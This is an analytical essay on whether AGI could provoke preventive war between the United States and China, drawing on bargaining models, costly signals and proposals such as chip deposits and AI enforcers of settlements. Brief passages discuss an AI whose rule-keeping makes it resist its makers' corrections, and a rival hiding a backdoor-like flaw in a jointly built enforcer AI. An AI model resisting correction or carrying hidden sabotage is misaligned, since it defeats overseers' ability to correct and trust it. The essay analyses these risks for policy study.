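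Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, expects AI to advance through many small steps and at different speeds in different fields. New discoveries would need testing, and factories would need time to make new weapons. Gradual shifts in power are easier to bargain over, as in the earlier example of a 15-year decline. Mazarr also doubts that threats of sabotage are credible, because he thinks neither country could hit the other's hundreds of AI-related targets without using nuclear weapons, and neither would know when the critical moment had come.

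*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, similarly argues that a country would have to turn AGI into wealth, military power or influence, and might not always succeed. China might also prefer to let the United States develop AGI first and then copy it. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, thinks a government with that plan could see a preventive attack as counterproductive.

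These arguments are weaker if progress is fast. Mueller did not expect AGI before the 2030s. In the same volume, Miles Brundage expected that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Fearon's argument relies on countermeasures that take time to build. He accepts that AGI could weaken existing nuclear forces until their owners adapt, and that fear of a first strike could make a crisis more dangerous in the meantime.

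A war could also start because leaders wrongly believe that AI will be decisive. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises about how the United States should respond to the development of AGI. Participants who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response. CNAS recommends that the United States run an exercise to explore when and how it might try to block a Chinese AGI project. Such an exercise would not commit the United States to anything, but Chinese officials can read the recommendation and might conclude that the United States is considering blocking their project.

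### What visible progress would do

In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous period is before AGI arrives, when rivals are unsure what the other has and assume the worst. She compares it with the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through repeated crises. In her view, faster progress could be safer if governments could follow it through published test results, computing power and energy use, without needing to see the code.

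Kreps also hopes that AGI will help governments predict how rivals would react to a blockade or sanctions. If both sides' simulations gave similar answers, leaders might make fewer mistakes about each other. That would help if, as Fearon suspects, poor reasoning causes more disagreements about strength than secrets do. But similar answers would not solve the commitment problem, because if both governments' simulations showed that one would soon dominate the other, the one facing domination would have a stronger reason to attack.

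Brundage thinks the speed of the race is dangerous because it encourages companies and governments to neglect safety. In 2025, leading AI companies typically gave outside testers a few days or weeks with a new model, whereas in 2023 companies had sometimes held models back for many months. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had policies that allowed them to relax their safeguards if competitors did. Seeing clearly that a rival is close behind could therefore make each side go faster. Brundage wants governments to agree on safety standards and check that everyone follows them.

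Mueller notes that sharing technology and information can reduce suspicion but also increase a rival's ability to attack. Mazarr and two colleagues warn that if states threatened to sabotage each other's AI projects, the result would be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each state would watch the other so closely that an ambiguous sign could start a war.

Delaney describes how the United States could expand its training runs so gradually that no single step seemed to justify an attack by China. But he argues that a vague threat can still deter the leading state, because it does not know how far it can safely go. China could also start with cyberattacks and minor sabotage, which would show how seriously it took the danger and leave time for negotiation.

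The newsletter Import AI describes a dilemma for people who advise governments. Leaders need to know how powerful AI may become, but leaders who expect it to be powerful may be more willing to attack.

Visible progress is most likely to calm a rival that overestimates the leader. A rival that learns it is about to fall permanently behind has a reason to act soon, like the state in the earlier example that attacked after an inspection showed that its opponent was rising. The rival most needs to know how the leader would use its advantage, and the leader may not know that yet.

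### Why present sincerity is not enough

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest ask how the United States could show that it would not threaten other countries' survival, even if AI gave it the power to do so. They identify two problems. The power-shift problem is that a penalty large enough to deter the United States today may be trivial once AI has made the country far richer and stronger. The type-shift problem is that a restrained country may later become aggressive, because new leaders take over or because power changes the current ones.

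To illustrate the model with numbers, suppose the leading state and its rival would each lose 10 in a preventive war. If there is no war and the leader later dominates its rival, the rival loses 100, an aggressive leader gains 50, and a restrained leader gains nothing. If neither war nor domination happens, both get 0. The rival will therefore attack if it thinks the chance of domination is above 10%.

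The leader could try to prove its restraint with a costly signal. The model compares four kinds, which differ in when the leader incurs the cost and whether its later behaviour affects the size of that cost.

| Kind of cost | When the leader pays | Example | Would it restrain an aggressive leader? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now, whatever it does later | Research on making AI respect other countries' sovereignty | No |
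| Installment | Later, whatever it does | Continued funding for that research | No |
| Tying hands | Later, only if it dominates | Public anger at a broken promise | Yes, if the penalty is above 50 |
| Reducible | Now, with a refund if it shows restraint | A deposit held by a third party | Yes, if the deposit is above 50 |

Sunk and installment costs fail because an aggressive leader has more to gain from avoiding a preventive war. A restrained leader would give up as much as 10 to prevent one, while an aggressive leader would give up as much as 60, because it would also gain 50 from domination afterwards. An aggressive leader would therefore accept any cost that a restrained one would.

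The other two kinds work by changing what an aggressive leader wants to do. If the penalty is above 50, the rival doesn't need to know which type of leader it faces, because neither type would dominate it. In one special case, a penalty can also reveal the leader's type. Suppose an aggressive leader is so afraid of being overtaken that showing restraint would lower its payoff by 20. It would rather fight immediately than accept a penalty above 60, so only a restrained leader would agree to such a penalty.

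Real penalties may fall far short of this. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, particularly if the United States benefited. Other governments usually punish a broken promise in later dealings, but a dominant state might no longer need their cooperation.

The type-shift problem makes proof of sincerity less useful. Suppose a perfect lie detector shows that the leading state's government has no wish to dominate anyone, but there is a 4% chance each year that the state turns aggressive. If it will gain its advantage in four years, there is a 15% chance that it will have turned aggressive by then. That is above the rival's limit of 10%, so the rival attacks even though it knows the government is sincere.

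Patell and Guest argue that such changes can also undermine penalties. But in their model, a penalty large enough to restrain an aggressive leader would also restrain one who became aggressive later. The change is a problem only if the penalty was already too small or a later leader wants domination more than anyone had allowed for. A strong penalty is therefore more reliable than proof of good intentions.

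Patell and Guest are more hopeful when the rival is unsure whether the leader will gain a decisive advantage. A rival that is certain of this will stay at peace only if it thinks the chance that the leader would use the advantage is at most 10%. If the leader has only a 50% chance of gaining the advantage, the rival can tolerate a 20% chance that the leader would use it. If the chance of gaining it is 20%, the tolerable chance of use can be as high as 50%. Modest reassurance may then be enough, especially if the rival expects to catch up eventually and needs the leader's promise to last only until then.

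Revealing more about AI progress could therefore make reassurance harder. If an inspection proved that the leader was certain to gain the advantage, promises that were enough to prevent an attack before the inspection might no longer be enough.

### Making promises harder to break

The next table sorts the main proposals by how they would reassure a rival.

| Proposal | What it does | Main weakness |
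|---|---|---|
| Diplomacy, and appointing officials known for restraint | Reveals information | Aims and officials can change |
| Markings or special hardware that identify military AI | Reveals information | Does not show how a state will use its power |
| Requiring legislators' approval for a first strike | Changes incentives | The political penalty may be too small |
| A deposit that the leader loses if it attacks | Changes incentives | AI may make the deposit trivial |
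| Automatic damage to the leader's own systems if it strikes first | Changes incentives | A false alarm could be disastrous |
| AI that refuses to help dominate other countries | Removes options | The owner could retrain or replace it |
| Weapons that work only in defence | Removes options | Someone could fake an attack |
| Trusted AIs that control both sides' weapons | Removes options | One side could sabotage them |

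Diplomacy is weak evidence of what a much stronger state would do, but regular contact can show whether its aims are changing. According to CNAS, the American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would require military AI to use distinct hardware, markings or safety procedures. They think companies would join to win government contracts and avoid being shut out of valuable markets.

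Giving Congress more control over war would make it harder for an American president to act alone, but Patell and Guest warn that such a law would need careful wording. One 2014 bill applied only to combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or was likely to last, more than a week. An attack by AI-enabled weapons might involve no soldiers and be over in hours. Even a well-written law could backfire, because new rules for AI weapons might lead a rival to think such weapons were nearly ready.

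A deposit would not rely on public opinion. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy them. Unlike a cash deposit, the chips would never have to be returned, so the United States could not wait to get them back and then attack. It might try to capture them by force, but it would have to strike the host and the rival at the same time.

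Patell and Guest also consider a mechanism that would, for example, cut the power to important American military data centres if the United States struck first. The 2015 Iran nuclear deal contained a non-military version of this idea. If a party reported a serious violation, United Nations sanctions would return automatically unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A mechanism that disabled military systems would need far more reliable evidence, because an enemy that could fake a first strike could trigger the mechanism and disarm the United States.

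Some measures would make domination impossible rather than just more difficult. Developers could train AI systems to refuse to help with it or to build any successor without the same rule. But an AI that reliably protected this rule would also resist its makers' attempts to correct a mistake. Someone could use the same method to make harmful rules permanent. Even an AI that followed the rule might make a scientific discovery that people later turned into a weapon.

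Weapons could also have built-in limits. The engineer Eric Drexler suggested in the 1980s that future weapons might be built to fire only after an enemy attack. They would have to make up a large share of a country's arsenal, or the country could attack with the rest. Its government might fake an enemy attack to unlock them, and an enemy might hide a real attack to keep them locked. In negotiating how the weapons would detect an attack, each side would have reason to favour tests it secretly knew how to fool. A ban on entering certain territory would be simpler, since a weapon would only have to track its own location, but it would also prevent a missile from retaliating inside a rival's territory.

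Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept the most drastic of these measures today, and are not sure it should. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) prefer a plan that does not depend on a rival's restraint. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter new AI-enabled weapons, whoever is ahead in the race. Mazarr would add formal pledges by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI projects.

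A state that can always retaliate has less need to trust anyone's future intentions, so protecting its nuclear forces could make preventive war less attractive. Protecting its data centres discourages attacks, but also makes it harder for rivals to stop the state if it tries to dominate them.

### AIs that would enforce a settlement

A more radical proposal from 2026 is for rival governments to hand their weapons to AI systems that would enforce a settlement between them. Within a country, people can rely on contracts because courts and police enforce them. The American states went further and gave control of military power to a federal government. Rival great powers have never had an institution they all trusted with so much force. Compared with any human institution, an AI might be able to offer a stronger guarantee that it would keep following the same rules.

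The proposal would work roughly as follows:

1. Governments come to rely on AI systems to run much of their armed forces and economies, and learn to trust their advice.
2. These systems examine both sides' confidential information and find a settlement that each government prefers to war.
3. They build an enforcer, perhaps by training a new AI together, inspecting it and keeping it in joint custody.
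4. The governments give the enforcer enough weapons to punish anyone who breaks the settlement.
5. Small agreements grow into larger ones, because both sides would rather give up their military power for good than keep worrying about each other's.

This resembles Dai's suggestion that two AIs might build a third to act for both. It would solve the problem of a rising state that cannot promise to be generous later. It could also make a lottery over an indivisible prize binding, because the loser could no longer fight. It might not help rivals who want to harm each other for its own sake, since they might prefer war to any settlement.

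One side might sabotage the enforcer while helping to build it, by hiding a flaw that could make it favour that side years later. The tools for finding such flaws might also be flawed. Supporters reply that inspection only has to be good enough to make the settlement better than the alternative.

How good that is depends on how bad war would be. In the earlier example, a binding 75% share was worth 7.5 to the declining state, and war was worth 7.2. If sabotage would leave the state with nothing, it could accept at most a 4% chance of sabotage. If war would destroy half of the territory's value instead of a tenth, war would be worth only 4 to the state, and it could accept up to about a 47% chance of sabotage.

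A state that expects to win the race may also delay the talks. In the same example, the rising state would get 2.5 from the binding settlement, but at least 6.57 if its rival waited a year without attacking. It should therefore sign at once if it expects an attack, but stall if it thinks it can hide its progress. A rival that suspects stalling has a reason to attack before the enforcer is ready. The proposal works only if AI makes a trustworthy agreement possible before it gives one side a decisive lead.

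Even a successful settlement could be bad for most people. Its terms would reflect who held power when the governments made it. If the AI systems were loyal to leaders personally, the leaders of a few major powers could divide the world's resources among themselves. An enforcer strong enough to punish any government could also put down any rebellion, and it would not grow old or face a foreign rival. The settlement could include a procedure for changing its terms, but the easier they were to change, the less a weak state could rely on them.
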